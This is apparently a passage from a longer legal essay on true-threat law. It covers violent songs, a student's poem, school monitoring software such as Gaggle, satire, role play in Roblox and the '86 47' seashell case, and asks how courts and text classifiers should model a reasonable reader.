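Racial stereotypes about rap complicate any reading of *Knox*. The brief cites experiments in which people judged the same lyrics more harshly when researchers labeled them rap instead of country. An earlier case from Tennessee doesn't have that complication. Franklin Delano Jeffries II, who was fighting over visits with his daughter, posted a video of himself singing "Daughter's Love" and playing a guitar painted with an American flag. Parts of the song are tender passages about fathers and daughters, but he also sings, "Take my child and I'll take your life," a line quoted in the legal blog post *Subjective Intent and Threats*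 (2012).

Jeffries did not name the judge, but he opened with "This song's for you, judge" and closed by telling him to "do the right thing July 14", the date of the coming hearing. The trial court found this enough to identify the local judge in the case (Balasubramani, 2010, *Court Finds That Threatening Video Posted to YouTube and Facebook Can Constitute...*). Jeffries shared the video with friends, family and the media (Justia, *United States v. Jeffries*, 2012). A jury convicted him under the federal statute that prosecutors later used against Elonis, and he received 18 months in prison.

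A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Jeffries* in August 2012. *Bursting Bottles* (2014), a law review article, describes the case as the first reported prosecution under that statute over a song or video. Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that a law against "any threat" makes no exception for sung threats.

Neither court let musical form excuse a threat that listeners had good reason to take seriously. Form can still affect whether they have good reason, as it does with Ice Cube's song or a rap battle. But the songs in Knox and Jeffries both targeted real people whom listeners could identify, and included details that tied the violence to the singer's own dispute with them. In both cases, the target was about to take part in the singer's court case, as a witness or as the judge.

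Violent vocabulary would not have been enough to tell these songs from protected ones. N.W.A's lyrics include a promised "bloodbath" of police officers and a boast about shooting them as a sniper, while much of Jeffries's "Daughter's Love" is gentle. A classifier that relies mainly on violent words could easily score the N.W.A song higher. It could detect the officers' names in Knox's lyrics and the date in Jeffries's, but it would need court records to identify the officers as witnesses or to connect July 14 with a hearing.

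### Under the recklessness rule

Knox's convictions would very probably survive *Counterman*, which requires an objective threat and at least recklessness. The trial judge found that Knox specifically intended to intimidate the officers, which is well above recklessness, and the Pennsylvania statutes he broke already required more than recklessness. The judge also called the song a "true threat directed to the victims", and Knox had not disputed the objective part of the test.

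If the judge had doubted that Knox wanted to frighten anyone, recklessness would have been easier to prove than intent. Some lyrics suggest that he saw the risk. He raps that his mother told him not to record the song, and he addresses a "Mr. Fed" who may be listening. But those lines are evidence of what Knox knew only if he is speaking as himself and not as Mayhem Mal, and the two sides disagreed about that. The pair's habit of putting their songs online is better evidence that he expected the police to hear this one, because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the lyrics.

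Jeffries's conviction is less secure. His jury had to decide only how a reasonable person would take the song. Sutton followed his court's precedents and upheld that test, but he wrote a separate opinion doubting that the statute should allow a conviction without proof of the speaker's intent. Three years later, *Elonis* held that a reasonable person's reading is not enough to convict under that statute. A new jury might well convict Jeffries, who addressed the judge directly and sent the video to the media. But according to the Daily Dot, his lawyer told The Wall Street Journal that he was venting and "never dreamed this message would get back to the judge".

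That jury might also see more evidence. The trial judge had excluded Jeffries's other videos, according to *Sixth Circuit Affirms Conviction for Threat Posted to YouTube* (Balasubramani, 2012). Those videos matter little if the only issue is how a stranger would hear this one song, but they could help show how Jeffries expected people to take it.

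## In re George T.: a student's poem, and software that reads students' writing

Jamal Knox and Franklin Jeffries each sang about people they had a grievance against. George T., a 15-year-old in Santa Clara County, California, had no known quarrel with the two girls he was accused of threatening, and his poem named nobody. His case reached the state's highest court in 2004. Schools now use software to search the writing of millions of students for lines like his.

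### "Dark Poetry"

Near the end of an honors English class on Friday, March 16, 2001, George asked a classmate, Mary S., whether the school had a poetry class, and handed her three sheets of paper. He had been at Santa Teresa High School for about two weeks. On one sheet he had written a note saying that the poems described his feelings and asking whether they described hers. Mary read only "Faces", which George had labeled "Dark Poetry". Its speaker envies the happy, intelligent students around him and says that behind his cheerful face he is "Dark, Destructive, & Dangerous". Near the end he says, "I can be the next kid to bring guns to kill students at school." Then he tells parents to watch their children "cuz I'm BACK!!"

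Mary gave the pages back and left campus in fear, according to Justice Carlos Moreno's opinion in *In re George T.* (2004). Eleven days earlier, a student in Santee, California, had shot and killed two students and wounded 13 other people. George also gave a copy of "Faces" to Erin S., who was late for class and put it in her pocket unread, and a different poem to Natalie P., who considered herself his friend.

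On Saturday Mary emailed her English teacher that the poems were about how George was "going to be the next person to bring a gun to school", though the poem doesn't say that. The teacher, who would not read the poem until the court hearing, called Mary, heard how shaken she was, and contacted the principal and the police.

On Sunday officers went to the house where George was staying with his uncle and asked him whether there were any guns there. He nodded. His uncle, surprised that George knew about them, handed over a handgun and a rifle. George gave the officers another poem, "Faces in My Head", which he had written that morning. Its speaker says he would probably be "the next high school killer". The officers took George into custody. On Monday Erin found "Faces" in her jacket, read it for the first time in the vice-principal's office, and burst into tears.

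George testified that the poem was "just creativity", written on a bad day when he had forgotten his lunch money. He and his friends often joked about becoming "the next Columbine kid", a reference to the 1999 school massacre in Colorado, so he expected Erin and Natalie to take the poems as jokes. He had added the label so that anyone who found the poem, such as his mother, would know it was only an expression. He denied giving Mary any poems but could not explain how she knew what "Faces" said. A juvenile court judge found that he had criminally threatened both girls and ordered him to spend 100 days in juvenile hall. An appeals court upheld the finding over a dissent.

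### "Can" and "will"

California's threat statute had five elements. Prosecutors had to prove that George willfully threatened a crime that would kill or seriously injure someone, and that he specifically intended the girls to take his words as a threat. That intent requirement is stricter than the recklessness standard that *Counterman* later set as the national minimum. The threat itself had to be "so unequivocal, unconditional, immediate, and specific" that it conveyed "a gravity of purpose and an immediate prospect of execution". The girls also had to be in sustained fear, and that fear had to be reasonable.

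Because of the word "so," California courts treat the four adjectives as factors to weigh. A vague or conditional statement can therefore still be a criminal threat if the circumstances make its meaning clear.

An appeals court normally asks only whether a reasonable judge could have reached the verdict. Because George had a plausible free-speech defense, the California Supreme Court examined the whole record for itself, deferring to the trial judge only on matters such as which witnesses to believe. It unanimously reversed the finding.

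Moreno reasoned that most of the poem describes feelings and that only the last two lines could be a threat. Mary and the trial judge had both taken "I can be the next kid" to mean that George would be. Moreno wrote that "can" does not mean "will", and that a speaker who says he is able to kill has not said that he plans to.

This distinction is a weak basis for deciding a case, because people also use "can" to make threats, as when an extortionist says he can burn a shop down. Moreno also wrote that reasonable people do not read poems literally, yet his argument depends on the literal meaning of one verb, and he barely discussed the warning to parents that follows it in the poem.

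The surrounding facts support the result better. George had no history of conflict with the girls, made no threatening gesture, and did nothing to suggest to them that he was about to act. In his note, he asked whether Mary shared his feelings and did not invite her to join a plan. Moreno did not count the uncle's guns against George, presumably because the girls knew nothing about them, so the guns could not have changed what the poem conveyed. An officer trying to prevent a shooting would have considered the guns among the most important facts.

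A group of writers that included J. M. Coetzee and Neil Gaiman had asked the court to adopt a strong presumption that poems are not true threats. The court declined, and gave the example of a rhyme that begins "Roses are red" and ends with a promise to kill the reader's family. At oral argument, Justice Janice Brown had offered a bank robber's version of the same rhyme, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boy's 'Violent Poem' Conviction Is Appealed*.

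### Investigating and punishing

Justice Marvin Baxter concurred in the result but thought the poem "menacing by any common understanding". He pointed out that George had pressed it on two schoolmates who hardly knew him, days after the Santee school shooting, and had admitted choosing the subject and timing for shock. Baxter found Mary's terror and the school's concern entirely reasonable, and said the authorities would have been remiss not to respond quickly and vigorously.

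Moreno also thought the school was "amply justified" in acting, and noted that the two Columbine killers had written violent poems for their English classes. How much suspicion that fact should cast on another student depends on how many harmless students also write violent poems. Both justices agreed that a frightening poem was a good reason to investigate George but not enough to convict him.

School discipline falls between the two, and courts have given schools more leeway. In 2007 a federal appeals court upheld a student's suspension for a story about a classroom shooting. The student, Boim, called the story "creative fiction". Education Week (2007) reported that the judges cited at least 10 school shootings in the eight years before she wrote it.

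California has since made threats against a school criminal even if they identify no specific person, a change that the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bill to prosecute threats against schools, workplaces* (2025) describes as closing a loophole. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 19* (2025) kept the "unequivocal" wording and the requirement of specific intent, and it sends eligible minors to support services first. The fact that "Faces" named no victim would be less of an obstacle for a prosecutor today, but the prosecutor would still have to show that a poem saying "can" made an unequivocal threat.

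### How monitoring software produces an alert

Mary's email took a day to reach her teacher. Software can now send a student's words to a principal within the hour. One of the main vendors, Gaggle, tracked about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 US school districts as of March 2025, according to the Seattle Times and Associated Press reporters Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*

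An algorithm first scans what students write or search for on school laptops, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. It runs day and night and, according to the law journal post *Beyond the Classroom*, compares the text with a proprietary list of profanity and words about violence, self-harm, bullying and drugs.

When the algorithm flags something, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. Gaggle says in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* that it anonymizes student information, which protects privacy but also means the reviewer cannot know much about the writer.

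The reviewer then chooses a category. Gaggle (2023) listed three in a description of its product for web searches. The reviewer takes no action on a search related to schoolwork, emails the school about "questionable content", and phones immediately about a "possible student situation", meaning an imminent danger. School staff decide what to do next. If nobody answers an urgent call, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

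Gaggle scanned nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year, according to its *2025 Student Safety Report*. Its staff reviewed more than 8.7 million of them, dismissed about 94%, and forwarded 482,203, including 26,855 by emergency call. In *Unlocking Student Safety*, Gaggle argues that only people can reliably tell "Hit me with the next question" from "My mother hit me again". Current language models can easily tell those two apart. Mistakes are harder to avoid when the meaning depends on facts outside the text, and an anonymized screenshot leaves out many of those facts for a human reader too.

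### Two-thirds of the alerts in Lawrence

Vendors rarely publish their error rates, but the Associated Press obtained figures for one district through a records request. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reported that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents over 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. One student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also deleted photographs from a photography class after mistakenly detecting nudity in them.

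These alerts had supposedly passed human review. Gaggle advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" on its *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* page, but doesn't explain what the percentage is a share of. If Gaggle divides its false alarms by everything it scans, the figure means almost nothing, because the 482,203 incidents in 2024–25 were about 0.007% of all items scanned. The rate would be far below 1% even if every alert were wrong. A principal needs to know the precision, or the share of alerts that are right, which was a little over a third in Lawrence.

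Lawrence is only one district, and it later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts. Its figures combine suicide, violence, nudity and other concerns, so they don't show how well Gaggle recognizes threats in particular. They also don't show how many real dangers it missed.

Creative writing triggers some Gaggle alerts. A school in Vancouver, Washington, called student Bryn Foster to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. In one year, Gaggle flagged writing by about 10% of students in her district, but about one in four at her arts school. The arts students may simply have written more stories and poems, although we can't rule out from Bryan and Lurye's figures that more of them were in distress.

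### From an alert to an arrest

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", though she isn't. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to see a psychologist for an evaluation.

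The same chat contained the context that showed this was a bad joke and not a plan, so lack of information does not excuse the mistake. The law made it worse, because Tennessee had just begun requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to ask what a student meant. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

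Lurye also describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's own software detected the joke and the company alerted the FBI, much as chatbot companies now report some users to the police. Officers arrested her at school within hours.

An Arizona case shows how far monitoring can depart from threat law. N.M., a student at Marana High School, was at home drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes, the last of which said he would "shoot up" the school unless he got a better grade, and he read that one aloud to his mother. According to Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, he never sent or saved the email, but in less than an hour the principal phoned his mother about a threat.

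She explained that it was a joke. The principal suspended him for 10 days anyway and sought a further long-term suspension. But the Arizona Agenda reported that the school let him come to campus to take the PSAT, a standardized test. His lawyer argues that this shows the school never believed he was dangerous, and it is hard to see another explanation. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) filed a brief in the family's federal lawsuit, which was still pending in September 2026.

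N.M.'s sentence is more explicit than anything in "Faces", so a system that scores text would probably rank it as the worse threat. But a true threat has to communicate something to someone, and N.M. had communicated his joke only to his mother. The principal read it because the software sent her a copy.

### What the schools say in reply

Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. One school board member defended it as a trade "for the greater good". Gaggle claims to have helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25, but nobody can know how many of those students would have died without an alert.

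Some individual cases are persuasive. In one described by The New York Times in December 2024, a school counselor forwarded an alert about a girl to the police, and the adults who went to her home found that she had already taken about 15 pills and rushed her to the hospital. The same report describes three officers in Connecticut who arrived around midnight to question a 17-year-old about suicidal language on her laptop. The language came from a poem she had written years earlier. In the Seattle area, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim deliberately used Gaggle by typing messages they knew a staff member would read.

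Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence, and they cite a 2023 study by the research organization RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The outcomes of alerts are also hard to interpret. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations. Some of the hospitalizations may have saved lives, but a lawyer who works on such cases told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

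The most convincing rescues involve students who were in danger themselves, and none required anyone to decide whether a student meant to threaten other people. If a counselor asks a girl about a sad poem and it turns out to be fiction, the mistake usually leads only to an awkward conversation. A school that suspends a student for a violent poem is making a much stronger claim about what the student meant, so it needs much better evidence.

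Even gentle follow-up can discourage students from writing. A girl in Oklahoma told reporters that after learning about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop because she was "too scared to be curious". Youth organizations had defended private expression in *George T.*, urging the court not to let George be punished for putting his feelings into a poem, since mental health professionals recommend such writing. One group added that such writing gives adults a chance to step in early.

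### The lawsuit in Lawrence

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, they accuse it of violating their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches by conducting "drag-net searches" of all students' work without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The complaint cites art and journalism projects that the software flagged and seized. Administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from monitoring, but the students say the district never honored the agreement.

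The district denies violating anyone's rights. It let its Gaggle contract end and asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used the software. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods. When student journalists asked for records about the switch, the district tried to charge them almost $13,000.

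Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled in 2026 that the district had broken the state's open-records law and had not acted in good faith. In July she ordered it to pay about $113,000 in the students' legal costs. The ruling does not settle whether the monitoring is constitutional. A jury trial is due in January 2027, according to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*.

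### If George had typed his poem

If George had written "Faces" on a monitored laptop, the words about guns and killing students would almost certainly have triggered a review that Friday. George's teacher called the police based on Mary's misquotation, but the reviewer would have had a screenshot showing the word "can" and the "Dark Poetry" label.

A software alert about the poem would not have shown that George handed it to Mary with a straight face, or that he had no quarrel with her. It also would not have included the account of Natalie, who had talked with him about poetry for hours after school and found him "mild and calm". The California Supreme Court had her testimony because his lawyer could call her as a witness. A principal who receives an alert can also ask a student's friends, but their answers can affect the punishment only if she asks before deciding on it.

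"Faces in My Head", the poem George gave to the police, would have been even harder for the software to judge. It sounds more threatening than "Faces", because "probably I would be" is closer to "will" than "can" is. But nobody at school had seen it, and neither finding against him relied on it. A scan of George's files would have flagged this poem, which he kept for his collection, as readily as the one that frightened the classmate he gave it to. School accounts usually record whether a student has sent or shared a file, so a vendor could at least include that in the alert.

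## Satire, jokes, role play and ambiguous symbols: who is the reasonable reader?

About a year and a half before George T. handed out "Faces", Christopher Beamon, a 13-year-old in Ponder, Texas, spent five days in juvenile detention over a school assignment. Beamon said his teacher had asked the class for a scary story about being home alone in the dark and hearing noises. He wrote about shooting a teacher and two classmates, and received a grade of 100, with extra credit for reading the story aloud. Then the principal read it and called the juvenile authorities, and Judge Darlene Whitten ordered Beamon's detention. The district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, declined to prosecute and said the boy seemed to have done what his teacher told him.

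In 2004 the Texas Supreme Court had to decide how a reasonable reader would take a newspaper's satire of Whitten and Isaacks, who had sued the paper for libel. Judges in threat cases rely on the same imagined reader but rarely describe them in detail. In a libel case, the issue is whether readers would take invented events as fact, while in a threat case it is whether they would take violent words as a serious statement of intent. Either way, someone has to decide what the reader knows and how carefully they read.

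### A six-year-old in ankle shackles

Two weeks after Whitten sent Beamon to detention, the Dallas Observer, an alternative weekly, ran a satirical article by Rose Farley headed "Stop the madness". It said that Whitten had now jailed a six-year-old, Cindy Bradley, for a book report on Maurice Sendak's picture book *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the story, the authorities shackled Cindy's ankles after reviewing a disciplinary record that included spraying a boy with pineapple juice. Farley also invented a religious group called the God Fearing Opponents of Freedom, or GOOF, and a quotation in which Isaacks said he had considered trying Cindy as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits".

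Several readers, a radio host and a newspaper at the University of North Texas believed the story, according to the press-freedom organization RCFP. A trial judge refused to end the libel case, and the Texas Court of Appeals agreed that a reasonable person could read the article as fact. The appeals judges noted that the article ran under the heading "News" and used officials' real names.

The Texas Supreme Court reversed in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004). Justice Wallace Jefferson wrote that the test is whether people could reasonably understand the article as describing actual facts, and concluded that they could not. He wrote that the lower court had underestimated the reasonable reader, who "is no dullard". She has ordinary intelligence and takes some care, though she doesn't know everything.

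The reasonable reader also reads to the end. Whitten and Isaacks complained that many people form an opinion after a few paragraphs, and Jefferson answered that such people are not reasonable readers. By the end she would have met a six-year-old who discusses Salinger and Twain, and a judge who calls for "panic and overreaction". Jefferson expected her to consider such clues together instead of testing them one at a time. He also assumed that she knows what kind of paper the Observer is and recognizes the Beamon case from the news. The Observer had published satire before, including advice to train passengers never to lend a handgun to a stranger.

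A label saying "satire" would have helped her, but Jefferson treated a disclaimer as one signal among many. The presence or absence of a label doesn't by itself determine whether a piece is a parody or a false factual claim.

### Why fooled readers did not settle the case

Jefferson wrote that satire will inevitably mislead some actual readers. He noted that a Beijing paper once repeated as news a story from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, that Congress was threatening to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof. He also noted that a Michigan sheriff's department issued an urgent warning after an Onion article about al-Qaeda telemarketers. If one fooled reader were enough to prove libel, nobody could safely publish satire. Jefferson quoted a California ruling that a court doesn't answer the question by "taking a poll of readers".

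This is a good reason not to let the most gullible reader's interpretation decide the case, but a weaker reason to ignore real readers altogether. If most people who knew the Observer and had read the whole article had believed that Cindy Bradley was in jail, a judge should have doubted his own view of what was obvious. The evidence in *Isaacks* was far weaker. It concerned a handful of people, some of whom may have read only the beginning.

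Jefferson also considered the newspaper's state of mind, because even if readers could reasonably take the article as fact, the officials had to show that the Observer knew this or was reckless about it. Farley and her editors testified in detail about how they had tried to make the joke obvious, for example by choosing a child too young for anyone to detain. The editor had answered each confused reader who wrote in and relabeled the online version as satire. Jefferson counted this in the paper's favor. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place, as RCFP reported.

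### A zombie joke in Louisiana

On March 20, 2020, in the first month of the COVID-19 pandemic, Waylon Bailey of Rapides Parish, Louisiana, wrote on Facebook in capital letters that the sheriff's office had ordered deputies to shoot "the infected" on sight. He added "Lord have mercy on us all" and the hashtag "#weneedyoubradpitt". Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, explained that the hashtag referred to *World War Z*, a 2013 zombie film starring Brad Pitt.

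Bailey was writing for his Facebook friends. According to the court opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Joke "We Need You Brad Pitt" Post at Start of COVID Pandemic*, he was bored during the lockdown and included the hashtag to "bring light to the fact that it was a joke". The Institute for Justice, which represented him on appeal, describes the exchange as banter in *Appeals Court Brings Zombie-Joke Lawsuit Back From the Dead* (2023).

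The sheriff's office read the post differently and assigned a detective, Randell Iles, that same day. Iles decided it was "meant to get police officers hurt", according to *Bailey v. Iles*, a summary by the police-training company Lexipol. By Bailey's account, as many as a dozen deputies in bulletproof vests approached him with their weapons drawn. Iles handcuffed him for the state crime of "terrorizing".

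Bailey sued and lost at first. The trial judge ruled that the post had created a "clear and present danger", although neither side had made that argument (Law & Crime). The Fifth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, revived the lawsuit. It found that the post was neither incitement nor a true threat (Hudson, 2023, *5th Circuit finds Facebook post protected speech, not incitement or a threat*). The judges thought this so clear that they also denied Iles the immunity that usually protects officers from such suits.

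Iles had the whole post in front of him, and he could have looked up the hashtag if he didn't understand it. In his defense, Bailey had imitated the style of an urgent bulletin, and governments were issuing orders in March 2020 that would have seemed implausible in January. But even a reader who believed every word would not have received a threat from Bailey. The post said the deputies would do the shooting, so that reader would have been afraid of them. Iles seems to have worried that somebody might attack officers in response, which is a question about incitement or false alarms, not about what Bailey himself intended to do.

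The joke also mocked the sheriff's office. In *Isaacks*, too, the officials who insisted that the satire could pass for fact were the ones it ridiculed. People have a reason to read a joke uncharitably when it is about them. The deputies, unlike Whitten and Isaacks, could also arrest the joker before any judge had considered what he meant.

### A virtual church and two alarmed players

The original audience does not always read words more innocently than outsiders do. In *United States v. Burger*, players in an online game raised the alarm, but a judge from outside their community thought the words were role play.

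Roblox is a platform where users build virtual places and visit them as blocky cartoon figures, or avatars. One place, "Church", had pews, a pulpit and a large cross. It had no tasks to complete, so visitors walked around and argued. Reporters from Court Watch, a newsletter about court filings, spent hours there. Within 20 minutes they had met skinheads arguing about race, a player in a Nazi SS uniform who denied the Holocaust, and avatars dressed as terrorists who debated the Qur'an.

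In January 2025 James Wesley Burger, an 18-year-old high school senior from Round Rock, Texas, made the statements in "Church" that led to the charges. According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Burger* (2026), he wrote on January 21 that he had guns in case the authorities tried to arrest him, and that he would detonate munitions and "take many with me". Two days later, using another avatar, he said he would attack a Christian concert in April and "deal a grievous wound upon the followers of the Cross". A user whose avatar was beside his promised to pray for him and told another user, in capitals, that his "brother" was about to carry out the attack.

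A player in Pennsylvania reported the first conversation to the FBI, and a player in Nevada reported the second. Court Watch reported that 24 FBI employees in tactical gear arrested Burger on February 28 as he left for school. Prosecutors charged him under the same statute as Elonis.

The third charge came from a program that Burger's uncle, worried about him, had installed on the computer to record what he typed. A few days after the second conversation, it recorded a message in Roblox about a music festival on "the 12 of Shawwal", a date in the Islamic calendar. Prosecutors say that date was April 12 and that a Christian concert was due to take place in Austin that day. The program did not record other players' words, so the evidence doesn't show who saw this message, what they had said before it, or how they responded.

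### The dismissal and the appeal

Judge Alan Albright dismissed all three charges in November 2025. In the ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Were Statements in Roblox Chats...* (2025), he reasoned that Burger was speaking as a character, to other players who were also in character, in a game that everyone understood to be fiction. He also found that the statements were not specific enough. He concluded that no reasonable juror could call them true threats.

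Burger's lawyers had argued, as a Justice Department brief put it, that he was merely "playing a virtual character in a video game". Prosecutors answered that there is no "avatar" exception for threats. They wanted to show that Burger had searched online for "Festivals happening near me" and for attacks by lone Islamic State terrorists, and that he had sent someone bomb-making instructions. Albright refused to consider this evidence because nobody who read the messages in "Church" knew about it.

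This reasoning fits the objective test, and the judges in George T.'s case treated his uncle's guns the same way. But a jury must also decide what the speaker realized, and the recipients' ignorance doesn't matter to that question. Prosecutors say that in December 2024 Burger warned another Roblox user that discussing some matter was "very unsafe" because it made the authorities suspicious. If he did, that is some evidence that he knew people could take such talk seriously, which is close to what recklessness requires.

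On March 19, 2026, three appeals judges unanimously reversed the dismissal because Albright had resolved, before trial, the disputed question of whether a reasonable player would have thought Burger was acting. They did not find that Burger had made threats. The two players who called the FBI could testify about whether he seemed to be acting, and jurors could consider their reactions. The appeals court returned the case to Albright for trial and refused the prosecution's request for a different judge.

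A Missouri case shows when a judge can decide alone. Before and during the 2013 World Series between St. Louis and Boston, a man named Metzinger tweeted about bringing a pressure cooker, a reference to the bombs at that year's Boston Marathon. A state appeals court ruled that the tweets were tasteless trash talk, not threats. Nobody in that case disputed that the context was sports rivalry, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, whereas the two sides in *Burger* disagree about what the setting means.

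The players' testimony deserves weight because they were there and, according to prosecutors, are experienced in telling role play from sincerity. But they are witnesses because the messages alarmed them. Players who saw the same messages and weren't alarmed had no reason to call the FBI, and no one has counted them. The Pennsylvania player has also since become an FBI source, which the defense can ask about.

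It is also unclear who the reasonable player is. Only 27% of Roblox users are 18 or older, and both tipsters were in high school, according to the reporter Peter Beck. A teenager may know the conventions of "Church" much better than a judge but have less experience of how extremists talk. The appeals court's knowledge of "Church" was secondhand. Court Watch pointed out that the court's description of the avatars closely follows the newsletter's article, which Burger's lawyers had drawn on in their brief. The judges said they could not tell whether the typical visitor sincerely held the views he expressed there.

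### "86 47"

James Comey, the former FBI director whom President Trump fired in 2017, posted an Instagram photograph of seashells on a beach that formed "86 47". Trump is the 47th president. "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, throwing someone out or, less commonly, killing someone. Federal prosecutors charged Comey with threatening the president.

On July 27, 2026, Comey asked a judge to dismiss the charges, according to ABC News' *James Comey files motion seeking dismissal of seashell indictment* (2026). His lawyers argue that the photograph was political speech and that he was only publishing "another person's statement of political opposition". They say online sellers offer thousands of items with the slogan and protesters regularly display it, according to the Associated Press' *Former FBI Director explains "86 47" seashells post* (2026).

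The prosecution maintains that the picture was a true threat. Soon after the post appeared, Trump told Fox News that the numbers meant assassination and that even a child would know it. That is a claim about how a reasonable reader would understand the post, and the merchandise is strong evidence against it, because people planning a murder don't usually publicize it. If thousands of people openly use a slogan to say that a president should leave office, a reader who knows this has little reason to choose the rarer, violent meaning when one more person posts it.

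Even if prosecutors established the violent meaning, they would still have to show that the message was a true threat, because "Kill the president" is a demand, while a true threat expresses the speaker's own intention. The ruling in Murfin's case helps them somewhat, but his post described a shooting outright, so nobody had to choose between two meanings of a number.

Comey's former job helps each side. A man who ran the FBI might know more criminal slang than most people, so he may have realized that the numbers could suggest violence. But readers also knew him as a career law enforcement official and a longtime critic of Trump, so they had far more reason to expect criticism than an announcement of violence. Comey took the picture down and wrote that it had never occurred to him that some people associated the numbers with violence. Jurors who believed him would have to conclude that he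 was not even reckless.

Some people who saw the photograph would have recognized the slogan from protests. Others would have seen only some shells and two numbers, and many of them presumably learned what "86" meant from officials who told them it was a call to murder, which would have influenced how they read the picture. Even a burning cross does not prove intent without its context, so there is much more reason for caution with a symbol whose ordinary meaning is peaceful.

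The Associated Press describes the seashell case as part of a retribution campaign by Trump's Justice Department, which had already charged Comey with lying to Congress. A judge dismissed that earlier case in November 2025 because the prosecutor's appointment was illegal. The seashell case was still pending as of late October 2026. In *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Roberts (2026) wrote that the prosecution's case looked comical but "may well go to trial".

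### Whose common sense?

An obvious objection to the reasonable reader is that judges imagine someone with their own education and sense of humor. These cases give the objection some support. Two Texas courts reached opposite conclusions about how a reasonable reader would understand the same newspaper article. A federal trial judge thought a zombie joke was dangerous, but three appeals judges thought no sensible officer could agree with him. At the hearing in *Burger*, Albright said he would acquit if he were on the jury, and he later ruled that no reasonable juror could convict.

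Jefferson's reasonable reader also belongs to a particular culture. She recognizes Salinger's name and finds GOOF ridiculous. A recent immigrant who had never seen an alternative weekly might miss several of the clues without being careless or stupid.

Some of these disagreements, however, were about who should decide. The lower Texas court held only that a reasonable person could be misled, so a jury should hear the case, and the appeals judges in *Burger* also said a jury should decide. Twelve jurors bring more kinds of experience than one judge. But a jury is not a complete answer, because jurors may still know nothing about Roblox, and Robert Watts's jury convicted him.

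A better answer is to require evidence of what the reader knows. Jefferson could point to earlier satires in the Observer, and anyone who disagreed could check them. Comey's lawyers can show a jury the merchandise, and Burger's can call other players as witnesses. The objection is strongest against a judge who simply announces how the words sound, and it loses much of its force if the judge states what the reader knows and proves that the real audience knew it.

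Writers can't reliably judge how their words will sound, either. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues had people send sarcastic and serious statements to a partner. In one experiment, senders expected their partners to recognize the tone about 78% of the time. Partners who read the statements in an email did so 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Those who heard the statements spoken did considerably better. The statements were not threats, so the results don't measure how often people mistake a violent joke for a plan. But they make it plausible that someone who was honestly joking would not foresee being misunderstood, and they suggest that a reader's confidence about the tone of a short text deserves little trust without other evidence.

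### Choosing a reader for a classifier

A classifier that received Counterman's messages one at a time would be like someone who stopped reading "Stop the madness" after a few paragraphs, and Jefferson did not consider such a person a reasonable reader. Giving the classifier the rest of the conversation is fairly easy.

Choosing the right audience is harder. The people who label a classifier's training examples may know as little about "Church" as Albright did, and a language model used in place of a reader may lack the same context. An operator could ask a platform's users to judge samples from it, but should choose those users at random. User reports alone would show how the most alarmed users, and sometimes the targets of a joke, read a post.

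Knowing that a place is full of role play should not settle whether a threat is serious either. As with disclaimers, automatically lowering every score in "Church" would help a sincere attacker. Useful evidence would include whether the speaker stayed in one character, whether he named a date, and how others in the conversation responded. Burger used two avatars on two days to talk about dying in an attack, which fits a person with a real preoccupation better than a single fictional persona. That would be a good reason for a human to review the conversation promptly, though it would not show that the other players were wrong to think he was acting.

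## State v. Skinner and later rulings: when lyrics may go to a jury

Prosecutors charged James Burger over his own words. In other cases, lyrics are only evidence of another crime, such as a shooting or a drug deal, and a judge must first decide whether jurors may hear them. The best-known ruling on this question is State v. Skinner, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2014. The defendant had left notebooks of lyrics in a car.

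### Thirteen pages of verse

On the night of November 8, 2005, a patrolman in Willingboro, New Jersey, found Lamont Peterson lying partly under an SUV with seven bullet wounds, unable to move his legs. On the way to the hospital, Peterson told police that Vonte Skinner had shot him. According to Justice LaVecchia (2014) in *State v. Vonte Skinner*, Peterson later explained that he had been shot for keeping money he owed Brandon Rothwell. He said that he and Skinner both sold drugs for Rothwell and that Skinner was the group's "muscle".

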